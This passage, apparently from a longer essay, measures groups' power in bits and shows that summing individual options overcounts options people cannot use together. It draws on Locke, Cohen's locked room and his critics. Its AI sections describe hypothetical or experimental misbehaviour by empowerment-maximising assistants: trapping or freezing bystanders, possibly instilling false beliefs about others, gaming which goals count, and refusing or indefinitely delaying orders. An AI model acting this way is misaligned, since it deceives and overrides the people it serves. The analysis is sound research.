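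People can take turns in some positions. Ten colleagues can each chair a committee for a year, although only one can chair it at a time. If a sports club rotated its championship in the same way, the title would no longer show who was the best player.

### First moves

Some options are open to everyone only until somebody takes them. Suppose any of ten people can register an unclaimed username. Either one of the ten will own the name or nobody will, so the sum is 10 bits and the joint count is 3.46 bits, as in the locked room. Once Ann has permanently registered the name, its ownership can no longer change, and both totals are zero. Both totals therefore depend heavily on whether they are measured before or after she registers it.

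Ownership may also create new options. If Ann claims a field instead of a name, she can plant it, build on it or sell it. To capture the full effect, a measurement has to include both the options she gains and the chance to claim the field, which the other nine lose.

In *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke argued that people can acquire property from the common stock by their labour, without everyone else's consent, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". He gave the example of a person taking a long drink from a river, which injures nobody because a whole river of the same water remains. In terms of options, the first person's claim does no harm if everyone else can still get the same kind of thing.

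Both parts of the condition matter. Suppose ten people may each claim one of ten plots of land. If the plots are equally good and nobody minds which one they get, each person's options are "have a plot" and "have none". All 1,024 combinations are feasible and the excess is zero. If the plots differ, each person has 11 options, the ten plots and none, and the sum is 34.6 bits. Since no two people can have the same plot, only about 235 million combinations are feasible, which gives a joint count of 27.8 bits and an excess of 6.8 bits. There is enough land for everyone, but what remains after the first claim may not be as good. If only one plot has a spring, ten people who need water are in much the same position as ten people with one key.

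Locke thought that a person could claim land and leave enough, and as good, for others when the world had few people, but not on the common land of England. There the law kept the land in common, and after an enclosure the rest would not be as good for the other users as the whole had been. He believed that enough land remained in "vacant" parts of America, but he also described people there who lived by hunting and gathering on land held in common. Whether a claim leaves enough for others therefore depends on whose uses one counts and whether one includes people who arrive later.

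Locke also argued that enclosure increases the supply of what land produces. He estimated that ten cultivated acres yield at least as much as a hundred left wild, so a person who lives off ten enclosed acres in effect gives ninety to everyone else. Latecomers may well have more food as a result, but they can no longer claim the enclosed land. A gain in one kind of option can offset the loss of another in the total without restoring the lost option.

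More supply removes a first-mover conflict only if the new items are as good as the old ones. A website can always allow longer usernames, but the supply of short ones is fixed. A limit of one plot per person would prevent the first arrival from taking all ten. Locke proposed a different limit, that people should take no more than they could use before it spoiled. He thought money had led people to accept larger holdings, because metal does not rot. Leases can let people take turns, because the land becomes available again when a lease ends.

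Patents also end after a fixed term. Any number of firms can use the same design at once, whereas two farmers cannot plant different crops in the same soil. The law makes firms' options exclusive during the patent's term to give inventors a reason to invent. When the patent expires, the conflict over using the design ends without anyone having to produce a second one.

### Goods that many people can use at once

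A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Donald Hirsch's example is knowledge that people can digitize and send around the world at no extra cost per copy. If ten people can each read a file or leave it unread, every combination is feasible and the excess is zero, as with the ten bicycles. An eleventh reader adds a full bit to both the sum and the joint count, while an eleventh person in the locked room adds very little to the joint count.

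Knowledge that many people can share can still create rivalrous options. Ten investors can all learn that a company is about to be sold, but only one can be the only investor who knows. Donald Hirsch recalls that when MIT put its course materials online, it stressed that they were not the same as an MIT education. Any number of people can read the materials, but the university has a limited number of places.

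The excess is zero for a non-rival good only when people decide about their own use of it. If ten people share one document, all of them can read it at once. But if any of them could also set its final version to yes or no, the excess is 9 bits, as with the shared light switch.

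## What an AI system that maximises the sum would choose

An overcount matters most when an AI system acts on it. The sum equals the joint count plus the excess, so an extra bit of either counts equally for a system that maximises the sum. The excess affects the system's choices only if it differs between the situations the system could bring about. It can be zero in one situation and more than half of the sum in another, and then the system may choose the situation in which the group can do less.

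### One car and one boat, or ten bicycles

Suppose a system can equip ten people in one of two ways. It can give them one car and one boat to share, each with room for one person, so that each of the ten can stay at home, drive or sail. Or it can give each person a bicycle, so that each can stay at home or ride. Both arrangements treat everyone alike. The designer assesses each person's options assuming that the other nine leave the vehicles free.

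With the shared vehicles, each person has three options, or 1.58 bits, and the sum is 15.85 bits. With the bicycles, each person has two options and the sum is 10 bits. The system therefore provides the car and the boat.

Only 111 combinations are feasible with the shared vehicles. In one of them everybody stays at home. In ten, one person drives and nobody sails, and in another ten, one person sails and nobody drives. In the other 90, one person drives and another sails. At most two people can be out at the same time, whereas all ten could go out with the bicycles. The joint count is 6.79 bits for the vehicles and 10 bits for the bicycles, so the bicycles rank higher by joint count even though the vehicles rank higher by the sum. By choosing the vehicles, the system loses 3.21 bits of joint count and gains 9.06 bits of excess.

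The reversal depends on group size. If n people share the car and the boat, n² + n + 1 combinations are feasible, compared with 2ⁿ if they all own bicycles. For four people the counts are 21 and 16, so the joint count is also higher for the shared vehicles, and choosing them is defensible. Each person gives up a ride that nobody can block but gets a wider choice. For five people the counts are 31 and 32, and the bicycles' advantage grows quickly in larger groups. With a hundred people, the sum is 58.5 bits higher for the shared vehicles, while the joint count is 86.7 bits lower.

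The result also depends on the number of vehicles. If the ten people share a motorbike as well, 1,021 combinations are feasible, almost as many as with the bicycles. A fourth shared vehicle raises the number to 8,501, or 13.05 bits. The joint count is then higher than for the bicycles, although at most four people can travel at once, because it counts every way of assigning people to vehicles, not how many people get to travel. A designer who cares mainly about the number of travellers would need a different measure.

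### Options that everyone could take and one person can use

A shared item adds an option for everyone who could take it, while a private item adds one for only one person. The system can therefore raise the sum with fewer items by providing shared ones.

Suppose the ten people start with no vehicles and 0 bits. If the system gives Ann a bicycle, the sum rises to 1 bit. If it instead parks one car where any of the ten can take it, the sum rises to 10 bits. The joint count is also higher with the car, at 3.46 bits compared with 1, because the group can now choose who drives, so sharing a single item is often sensible. But the sum overstates the gain from the car almost threefold, which matters when the system has to give something up to provide it. If nine of the ten people owned bicycles, the system would scrap all nine to provide one shared car, because the sum is 9 bits with the bicycles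 and 10 with the car.

The incentive grows with the number of people. Suppose a system can tell a thousand qualified people about one vacancy that they would otherwise have missed. Each gains the option of having the job, so the sum rises by 1,000 bits, as much as if each had received a bicycle, while the joint count rises by only 9.97 bits. Since an announcement costs far less than a thousand bicycles, a system with a limited budget would raise the sum most by opening single places to very large groups.

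### A total that penalises inequality

The inequality-averse total that Heitzig and Potham use instead of a plain sum is

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all people, I is a person's individual power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with k certain options contributes 1/k to the sum inside the logarithm, and P is high when these contributions are small. If Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 3, they contribute 1/2 and 1/8, which gives P = 0.68. If they have 2 bits each, they contribute 1/4 each and P = 1. The plain sum is 4 bits in both cases.

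Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. A plain sum of bits meets six of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| P0, individualism | The total depends only on the individual figures | Meets it |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which figure | Meets it |
| P2 | The total is continuous and rises whenever anyone's power rises | Meets it |
| P3, independence | A person with equal power in two situations does not affect their ranking | Meets it |
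| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | Fails |
| P5, delay invariance | Delaying all goals equally leaves the ranking unchanged | Meets it |
| P6, inequality aversion | Moving power from a more to a less powerful person raises the total, if their order does not change | Fails |
| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses to one person outweigh any gain to an equally powerful person | Fails |
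| P8, additivity for one person | One person's power in independent situations adds up | Meets it |

The first five axioms imply that the total must be calculated by applying some function to each person's power, adding the results and rescaling the sum. Delaying all goals equally subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, so under P5 an equal subtraction must not change any ranking. Only a straight line, which gives the plain sum, a rising exponential, and the negative of the falling exponential in the formula meet this condition. Either P6 or P7 alone excludes the straight line and the rising exponential, and P8 then fixes the logarithm on the outside.

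The axioms therefore exclude the plain sum because of how it treats powerful people. None of them concerns whether people can use their options together, and P0 rules out any such requirement because the individual figures do not contain that information. Heitzig and Potham list individualism among their first principles and do not argue for it separately, though they mention in a footnote that one could also measure the collective power of groups.

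With the individual figures used above, P is also higher for the shared vehicles. Each of the ten people contributes 1/3 with the shared vehicles and 1/2 with the bicycles, so P is −1.74 for the shared vehicles and −2.32 for the bicycles. Changing ξ cannot reverse this ranking, because when n people all have the same power I, the formula reduces to ξI − log2 n, which increases with I. P0 and P2 alone imply the same ranking, since everyone's individual figure is higher with the shared vehicles and the total must rise with each person's figure. Inequality aversion makes no difference because power is equal within each arrangement.

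| Arrangement for ten people | Sum | P, ξ = 1 | Joint count | Most who can travel at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share one car and one boat | 15.85 | −1.74 | 6.79 | 2 |
| Each owns a bicycle | 10 | −2.32 | 10 | 10 |
| They share one car | 10 | −2.32 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Nine own bicycles and one has nothing | 9 | −2.46 | 9 | 9 |

These values of P apply when the others do not interfere. Heitzig and Potham's procedure instead averages over the goals that other people might be pursuing, which changes the individual values.

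Inequality aversion can even strengthen the preference for contested options. In the table, P is slightly higher for one shared car that only one person can drive than for nine bicycles that their owners can all ride, because the formula gives extra weight to the person without a bicycle. The gap grows with the penalty for inequality, from 0.14 bits at ξ = 1 to 1.32 bits at ξ = 4.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. With that value, a gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit cannot offset reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, but gains to two others can. Suppose three people have two options each. If the system leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five each, the total of their contributions falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and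 P rises. In general, the protection holds against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each, so protecting a person against gains to nine others requires a ξ of at least 3.32.

But the formula protects each person's figure. When ten people share one car, each has 1 bit on the generous assessment, so everyone's last remaining choice counts as secure even though nine must stay at home if the tenth drives.

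Heitzig and Potham's allowance for human error can also reverse the ranking of shared vehicles and bicycles, but for a reason unrelated to rivalry. In their model, people pick the wrong option more often when they have more to choose from. With ζ = 2, two options give more individual power than three if people choose wrongly between two options more than about 22% of the time. A system that expected so many mistakes would provide bicycles. It would also avoid giving each person a private car and a private boat, even though all ten people could use theirs at once.

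### Soft maximisation and limits on lost power

Heitzig and Potham propose that the system choose at random, with probabilities that rise with the score, rather than always take the action with the highest score. This is partly to limit the damage if their measure misses an important aspect of power. A parameter β_r sets how strongly the system favours higher scores. If the arrangement is permanent, and the parameters for inequality, time and uncertainty all equal 1, the odds that the system chooses the shared vehicles over the bicycles are 1.5^β_r to 1. The shared vehicles then have a 60% chance of being chosen with β_r = 1 and an 88% chance with β_r = 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in a small simulation in 2025.

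With β_r = 1, the same rule applied to the plain sum would give a 98% chance. Each additional person adds 0.58 bits to the difference in the sum, while the difference in P stays at 0.58 bits. Random choice therefore offers little protection against the overcount when a system adds up bits for a large group.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit instead of a goal. The system would pursue some other task but could take only actions that it did not expect to reduce people's total power in the long run. With the figures above, this rule would permit the system to replace ten bicycles with one car and one boat, because P would rise. It would forbid the system to replace a shared car and boat with a bicycle for everyone, unless the designer first changed how the system measures power.

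### When someone uses a contested option

The sum also overstates the harm done when somebody uses an option. When one person leaves the locked room, the door shuts for good and the other nine lose their choice, which is a loss of 1 bit each and 9 bits in total. The joint count for the whole group falls by only 3.46 bits, from 11 combinations to one. Counting only the nine who remain gives a similar result. While the tenth person stayed put, the nine had ten feasible combinations, since any one of them could leave or all could stay, and going from ten combinations to one is a loss of 3.32 bits. The sum gives nearly three times that loss because it counts nine lost exits, when at most one of the nine could have left. In a room of a hundred people, one departure lowers the sum for the others by 99 bits, while the joint count for the whole group falls by 6.66 bits.

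When someone rides their own bicycle, the other nine lose nothing in either total. If Ann takes the shared car, the others lose 5.26 bits in the sum. They lose 3.19 bits in the total that counts the combinations open to them, which fall from 91 with both vehicles available to ten with only the boat.

The exaggerated loss can lead a system to block a departure that would help the group. Suppose the system controls the lock and looks only at each person's next choice. Once outside, Ann could go to either of two places, and she could send eight of the nine people still in the room a choice of two meals each. If she leaves, nine people have 1 bit each and the sum falls from 10 bits to 9, so the system keeps the door locked. Her leaving would raise the joint count from 3.46 bits to 9, because the meal choices do not conflict. P, with ξ = 1, falls from −2.32 to −2.46 if she leaves, so a system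 that maximised P would also keep her in. A system that looked further ahead might count some of the later choices before she left, and might then decide differently.

Yang and colleagues describe an office assistant that repeatedly reserves scarce meeting rooms for one manager, which leaves colleagues fewer slots. An assistant that maximised the sum over all the staff would have the opposite fault, because it could keep its score high by leaving the last free room empty for as long as possible. If ten teams could each have that room, they have 10 bits in total, and booking it for one team removes all 10.

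Any measure of open options falls when someone makes an irreversible choice, which can be useful. Heitzig and Potham show that, with a single person, a system that maximises their measure will sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the order was a mistake. Waiting also leaves the person free to change their mind. The system eventually obeys, because the person could not attain their goal if it never carried out their orders. In one example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the system asks once. Their proof does not cover several people with competing claims. In the locked room, letting Ann out would also end nine other people's options, and each additional person would increase the loss in the sum while her gain stayed the same. A system that used the sum could therefore delay far longer, or refuse.

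Another way to keep a contested option open is to influence what people expect of each other. Heitzig and Potham suspect that their system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make goals harder to reach. The bank run is a possible example, since depositors who expect no rush have no reason to start one. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions, which would discourage such deception and encourage the system to share those predictions.

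### Tests with a user and a bystander

The closest experimental evidence comes from Disempower-Grid, a suite of grid-world tests by Yang and colleagues. The user and the bystander are programs that each plan a route to a goal square and earn a reward for reaching it. The assistant does not know either one's goal. The two can have the same goal, and one's reward does not reduce the other's. In the first version of the study, both could stand on the goal square at once, but a corridor let only one of them through at a time, so they competed for passage rather than for the goal.

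Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that moves at random by adding up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They count the bystander as disempowered if the total is lower with the trained assistant.

They also prove a condition under which the bystander must end up disempowered. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's. The condition is that the trained assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other actions. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what the assistant does as well as on the layout.

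In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and acted on it. They used four environments that differed in what the assistant could do, with 100 randomly generated layouts in each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
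|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant only in the last two environments. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moves at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere.

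In one of the layouts where the harm was greatest, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and opening the corner never helped the user. None of these assistants had an objective that concerned the bystander.

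Yang and colleagues tested the equally weighted sum in a separate experiment with 110 layouts. The layouts differed in the positions of the goal and of a key that each person had to collect before entering the goal. The single-user assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts. It lowered the user's reward but significantly raised the bystander's.

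The gains over an assistant that moved at random were small. An appendix to the first version reports that, in layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended 2.08% above the random baseline on average. In the other layouts it ended 0.59% below, which was not a significant difference. The same appendix counts 51 layouts with an increase and 55 in which the bystander was still disempowered, which would make the share with an increase 48% instead of 52%. On either count, the summed objective mostly prevented the loss that the single-user assistant had caused and added little beyond that.

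Yang and colleagues regard equal weights as one possible choice, since the method does not determine whose empowerment should count for more. They also note that the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic with more bystanders.

Yang and colleagues' experiment does not test whether maximising the sum leads an assistant to create options that people cannot all use. They compared individual empowerment and rewards but not the joint count, so their results cannot show whether a higher sum came with more feasible combinations or fewer. Their estimation method also makes the overcount less likely, because it lets the other person move at random.

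Suppose Ann and Ben can each stay where they are or go through a corridor that only one of them can use. If the designer calculates each person's empowerment assuming that the other stands aside, the sum is 2 bits and the joint count is 1.58 bits, as in the locked room. Clearing a second corridor would raise the joint count to 2 bits but leave the sum unchanged, so the assistant has no reason to clear it. If each person instead tries to go half the time, and chance decides who gets through when both try, the sum is 1.10 bits with one corridor and 2 bits with two. An assistant that used this estimate would clear the second corridor. A proper test of the overcount would train assistants on both kinds of sum, in layouts where they could either open one contested passage or give each person a separate one. It would then compare the pairs of positions that the two people could reach together.

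### Work with larger groups

Nobody seems to have published such a test with several people. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation had one person, who could not open a locked door. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This showed that maximising power can produce useful help, but the simulation did not test what happens when people compete for the way out.

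Their 2026 paper has no experiments, and they acknowledge that they did not study people's ability to affect one another's power. They announce a follow-up paper on estimating their measures when the model of the world is too large for exact calculation. They hope this will eventually allow tests in large environments with real people. The follow-up does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

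*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) concerns artificial agents that influence one another, including a flock of 125 in which each agent maximises its own empowerment. Another experiment used two linked pendulums, each able to apply some turning force to itself. When each maximised its own empowerment, both could reach fairly high empowerment at once, but generally less than a pendulum that dominated the other. When the right pendulum instead maximised the left one's empowerment, giving the right one more turning force let the left one reach high empowerment in more of the conditions where the left one was weak. These results confirm that one agent's empowerment depends on another's strength and behaviour, but the experiments did not involve people who share an assistant.

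Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) also limit their proofs to one person and leave the case of several people as an extension. Their survey of earlier work includes a method for computer-game companions that combines the companion's empowerment with the player's and adds a term for the influence of one on the other. It also covers assistance games with several users, which combine the users' preferences instead of their options.

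A companion manuscript describes how a system that maximises people's ability to reach goals can game the choice of which goals to count. With several people, it could do this by describing contested options in more detail. If the system splits "drive" into "drive north" and "drive south" for the ten people who share a car and a boat, each person has four options and the sum rises by 4.15 bits to 20. The number of feasible combinations rises from 111 to 211, which adds only 0.93 bits to the joint count.

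## Whether mutually exclusive options should count for less: Cohen's locked room and its critics

The excess is an error only if a total of individual power ought to match what people can do together. Someone could accept every figure for the locked room and still defend the sum by arguing that ten people can each leave, so there are ten abilities to leave, and the total need not be lower just because people cannot use them all at once. Political philosophers have argued over this case since G. A. Cohen devised it. They discuss freedom rather than bits, but a designer must also decide whether an option counts for less when using it closes off other people's options and, if it does, whether to lower the figures for individuals or add a figure for the group.

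Most of these philosophers start from individualism about aggregation. Andreas Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, defines it as the view that a society's freedom is the aggregate of its members' overall freedom. The aggregate can be a plain sum or give extra weight to the people who have the least freedom. Schmidt finds the view in writers as different as Herbert Spencer and John Rawls, but he seldom finds an argument for it. Heitzig and Potham make the same assumption about power in their axiom P0.

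### Free to leave, as long as nobody else does

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen responded to a defence of capitalism on which nobody forces workers to sell their labour, because any of them could save up, open a shop and stop being a worker. Cohen, a Marxist, accepted that individual workers are free to leave their class but argued that workers as a class are still unfree. He used the locked room to show how both claims can be true.

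Cohen uses "free" in a sense common among liberal philosophers, in which people are free to do something if nobody would stop them. Some liberals add that they must also have the means to do it.

1. Nobody in the room is trying to leave, and nobody is going to try.
2. Pick any one of the ten. None of the other nine will get in the way, so this person could take the key and go, and is therefore free to leave.
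3. The same reasoning works whoever we pick, so each of the ten is free to leave.
4. At most one of them can leave, because the door then shuts for good.
5. Each person is therefore free to leave only on condition that the other nine do not use the same freedom.

Cohen concludes that the ten are individually free to leave but suffer from what he calls collective unfreedom.

The first premise requires that the other nine people would stay put even if the tenth went for the key, not just that they are staying put now. If Ben would race Ann to the key as soon as she stood up, and would win, then his sitting still now does not make her free to leave.

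For workers, the matching premise is that there are more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them. The philosopher George Brenkert challenged the inference from this premise to the conclusion that each worker is free to leave, and Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, repeated and defended it. The inference is safer in the locked room, where all ten people can reach the key, than in the labour market, where an empty shop shows only that somebody could become a shopkeeper. A worker with no savings may be unable to do so.

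The argument also makes each person's freedom depend on what the others want. If all ten are racing for the key, only the fastest is free to leave, but if all ten lose interest, they are all free to leave. An AI system that maximised the number of people free in this sense could raise it from one to ten by persuading everybody to stay. The sum of bits on the generous assessment does not have this fault, since it includes the exit for each person regardless of how much the others want to leave.

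### How unfree the group is

Cohen defines collective unfreedom for one type of action at a time. A group is collectively unfree to perform an action if its members cannot all perform it, and the smaller the share who could, the greater the unfreedom. In the locked room, only one of the ten people could leave. If the door let out nine, the group would be less unfree.

For the door that lets out nine, the excess is almost zero, but this ratio still reflects the tenth of the group who must stay behind. The ratio also doesn't grow with the size of the group. A coach with 40 seats for 100 people has the same ratio as a minibus with four seats for ten, but the excess is 5.14 bits for the coach and 1.41 bits for the minibus. However, the ratio cannot serve as a total. When ten people share one car and one boat, the ratio is one in ten for driving, one in ten for sailing and two in ten for going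 out at all, and Cohen's definition includes no way to combine these into one figure.

Cohen himself gives the example of a hotel with 100 guests that offers a trip on a 40-seat coach to the first 40 who apply. Only 30 guests want to go. By the reasoning used for the room, each of the 100 is free to go, since the others will leave at least ten seats empty. But the guests are collectively unfree, because 60 of them would have to stay behind if everyone applied. An objector will find it odd to speak of any unfreedom when everyone who wants a seat gets one.

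Cohen replies that whether an individual is free to do something does not depend on whether they want to do it. People who do not want to leave a locked cell have less to complain about than those who do, but they are still not free to leave. He sees no reason to treat groups differently. If all 100 guests wanted to go, we would say that they were not all free to go, and the number of seats is the same however many want to go.

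Cohen then explains why the word still sounds wrong. We assume that the hotel ordered one coach because it expected about 30 takers, and that it would have ordered more if more guests had wanted to go. In that case, the guests' collective unfreedom is merely technical. If there were only one coach in town, the limit would hold however many guests wanted to go, and their unfreedom would be more than technical. Cohen thinks the position of workers resembles this second case.

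The distinction fits Basu and López-Calva's comparison of a cocktail party with a train compartment. A host who knows that people at parties like to stand can sensibly put out ten chairs for a hundred guests, and would have put out more if expecting tired guests, but nobody can add seats to a moving train. Both places have one seat for every ten people, so neither the ratio nor the excess can be used to distinguish them. A designer would need to know how supply would respond if demand rose.

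There is still a tension in Cohen's position. Other people's lack of interest in the trip makes me free to go, because it leaves me a seat, but my own lack of interest does not. Suppose 40 of the 100 guests want to go and take all the seats. The other 60 are then no longer free to go, although the share who could go is still 40 in 100. Cohen himself writes that once enough people use their freedoms, "collective unfreedom generates individual unfreedoms". Schmidt finds it unclear whether Cohen thought collective unfreedom was bad only because it can lead to individual unfreedom.

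### A network that cannot carry every call

Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, separates three arguments in Cohen's work: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers are collectively unfree, and that they are forced to sell their labour. He argues against collective unfreedom using the example of a telephone network, which cannot carry a call from every subscriber at the same moment. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, Gray says we do not usually conclude that "the entire class of telephone users is rendered unfree by the system".

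Cohen could answer, as with the coach, that the subscribers' collective unfreedom is real but technical, because a telephone company builds for the demand it expects. He would not be embarrassed that his definition covers so much of ordinary life. Gray notes that Cohen approved of the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that such structures "pervade social life".

Subscribers can also take turns, like the passengers on the train. Suppose a network has 1,000 subscribers and 100 lines, and every call uses one line for ten minutes. Only 100 subscribers can make a call at the same time, but all 1,000 can make one within two hours. Taking turns doesn't help in the locked room, because the door never opens again. It also doesn't help after an earthquake, when every subscriber wants to call during the same ten minutes. Few people would then call the network's limit harmless.

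Gray's case is therefore a stronger objection to the excess than to Cohen. If each of the 1,000 subscribers can either call now or not, the sum is 1,000 bits, of which about 535 are excess. A system that treated every bit of excess as a loss to repair would install 900 more lines, even if no more than 30 people ever called at once. Cohen can say that the shortage is technical and leave it alone, but a total in bits cannot reflect that judgement.

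Schmidt uses the telephone example against a different view, that a person is free to do something only if everyone in the group could do it together. Under that view, no subscriber would be free to make a call even when nearly all the lines are idle. Cohen does not hold this view, because he insists that the individuals remain free.

### Restating the loss one person at a time

The philosopher Ian Carter thinks a group's freedom is the sum of its members' degrees of freedom and needs no separate measure. In his view, whatever is true in Cohen's claim can be restated as a claim about what individuals are unfree to do. He agrees with Cohen that a group can have more or less freedom depending on how property rights are arranged, and so denies Hillel Steiner's claim that a group's total liberty is constant.

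Carter's measure, as Schmidt describes it, counts sets of actions that one person could perform together. Suppose a gunman demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, so a list of single options shows no loss. But you can no longer keep both, and Carter's measure counts the loss of that pair. The measure also gives more weight to sets of freedoms that a person is more likely to have.

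Both features apply to the case of workers. To leave their class, most workers would have to work long hours, go without things and perhaps take on debt, which rules out many combinations of options that remain open to someone already rich. They are also less likely to succeed than a rich person is to stay rich. Each worker therefore has less freedom than each member of the bourgeoisie, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any claim about the freedom of the class.

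Carter's correction works less well for the locked room. Suppose each of the other nine people has a 10% chance of taking the key before Ann can, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If we count each person's exit as 0.39 of an exit, the group has 3.9 exits, although only one person can get out. If the chance is 1% instead, each exit counts as 0.91 and the group has 9.1. If nobody is ever going to take the key, the total is 10, the same as in a room that everyone can leave. The correction therefore has no effect in the case Cohen describes, as Schmidt also points out.

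Carter could accept the result. If it is certain that nobody will ever take the key, nobody will ever lose the option of leaving, and one may doubt that anything is missing. But most people would still prefer the other room, even if they were assured that their companions would stay.

Matthew Kramer, another liberal philosopher, tries to explain that preference without abandoning individual freedom. His book *The Quality of Freedom* aims to make each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom measurable, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Matthew Kramer*. It rests on two definitions, quoted in Times Higher Education's *You have every right to get angry* (2004). A person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. They are unfree to do it if they could otherwise do it but other people's actions, or dispositions to act, prevent them,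 whether or not they ever try.

Because dispositions count, Ann is unfree to leave if Ben would beat her to the key, even if she never gets up and he never has to run. In Cohen's room nobody has such a disposition, so all ten are free to leave, as Cohen says.

Kramer compares the two rooms by describing the options in more detail. Someone who moves from the room that everyone can leave to the room with one exit loses the freedom to leave without trapping the others, but gains the freedom to leave and trap them. Counting alone does not show which change is larger, so Kramer also considers the quality of each freedom. Being able to act without making other people drastically worse off is valuable, so the freedom lost is worth more than the one gained. Each person therefore has less overall freedom in the room with one exit, and so does the group.

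Kramer's answer ranks the two rooms correctly, but it gives no reason to expect the sum to be the right size. Suppose staying counts as one option, leaving without trapping anyone counts as another, and leaving while trapping the rest counts as half an option. (These weights are illustrative, not Kramer's.) In the room with one exit, each person then has log2 1.5 = 0.58 bits and the sum is 5.85 bits, compared with 10 bits in the other room. The joint count for the one-exit room is 3.46 bits. For the sum to match it, leaving while trapping the rest would have to count as 0.27 of an option, or 0.05 with a hundred people. Trapping 99 people is worse than trapping nine, so the weight should fall as the group grows, but the moral argument gives no reason for it to fall at that rate.

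Carter rejects Kramer's weights because he thinks that overall freedom depends only on how many freedoms a person has, not on how good they are. Schmidt finds the weights plausible but thinks they capture only half of what is wrong, because they reflect how other people's freedom depends on what I do but not how my freedom depends on what they do.

Schmidt separates the two with a variation called Just Sentence. Nine of the ten prisoners are guilty and you are innocent. If anyone leaves, the door locks in each remaining guilty prisoner for exactly the time they deserve, but it would lock you in for life. You must wait two hours before you may leave, and nobody ever does leave. Your leaving would wrong no one, so Kramer has no reason to count that option for less. Yet for two hours, any of the other nine could have locked you in for life by leaving. If that made you less free, it was not because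 your own leaving would have wronged anyone.

### Which groups to count

Cohen's separate figure for the group raises what Schmidt calls the selection problem. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community, a circle of hip hop fans and the set of people who share their surname. Anyone who counts collective freedoms has to say which of these groups matter, and Schmidt sees no basis for a rule that would decide this. Individualists can use the rule that what a group can do together matters when it is also something that individuals can do. For example, a member of a formation skating team can skate in formation only if the others turn up, and that freedom already appears in the member's own total.

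The ten people in the locked room form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and every one of those groups is collectively unfree to leave. Cohen's ratio is one in two for Ann and Ben and one in ten for the whole room. If we add 90 people who are already outside, 91 of the 100 could be outside together, and the group looks almost wholly free. So anyone can raise or lower the ratio by choosing a different group.

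This problem affects the joint count less. If each of the 90 outsiders gets a bicycle, the sum and the joint count both rise by 1 bit per person, so the excess is still 6.54 bits, all of it due to the ten people inside. A designer who takes one joint count over everybody affected does not have to choose among classes, congregations and surnames. The designer does have to decide who is affected, but so does anyone who adds up individual figures.

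Schmidt also argues for individualism on the grounds that freedom matters because it lets people pursue their own idea of a good life and change their minds about it, and because leaving people free is a way of respecting them. These are benefits to individuals. Schmidt recalls Isaiah Berlin's warning that a state can restrict actual people in the name of a collective's freedom, and adds, as a minor point, that individualism is simpler.

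These arguments show that freedom should matter for the sake of individuals, but not that a list of separate figures contains everything that matters to them. Each of the ten people in the room may care whether the others could come too. Cohen made a related point about workers, who may value solidarity and want to rise with their class rather than out of it. Schmidt replies to a similar point that it changes the subject from freedom to well-being. But a parent locked in with a child, besides feeling worse about leaving alone, lacks an option that the other room would provide, "leave with the child". Schmidt's own rule would count that option, since an individual either has it or lacks it.

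Frank Hindriks solves the selection problem by restricting which groups can be free or unfree. Schmidt reports that Hindriks ascribes freedom only to corporate agents, meaning groups that can make decisions, such as a company or a committee. Such a group is free to do something if it can do it as a group, and its members' individual freedoms are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. For example, two people acting as a team can open a heavy door that neither could open alone, while ten people who are each free to leave the locked room may form a committee that is not free to get everyone out.

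Under the restriction, ten strangers in the room are not a group that can be unfree, so the two rooms count as equal. If the ten set up a committee that votes, the rooms differ, because in one the committee could bring everyone out and in the other it could only choose who leaves. But setting up a committee doesn't change the door, so it seems odd that one room would count as better for the ten only after they had organized.

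Still, Hindriks's restriction shows that the joint count assumes the ten people can choose together among their 11 feasible combinations. Strangers who cannot talk to one another may be unable to do this. If Ann ought to leave because she is ill, a committee can send her, but ten strangers may all reach for the key or all hold back.

### The power to shut others in

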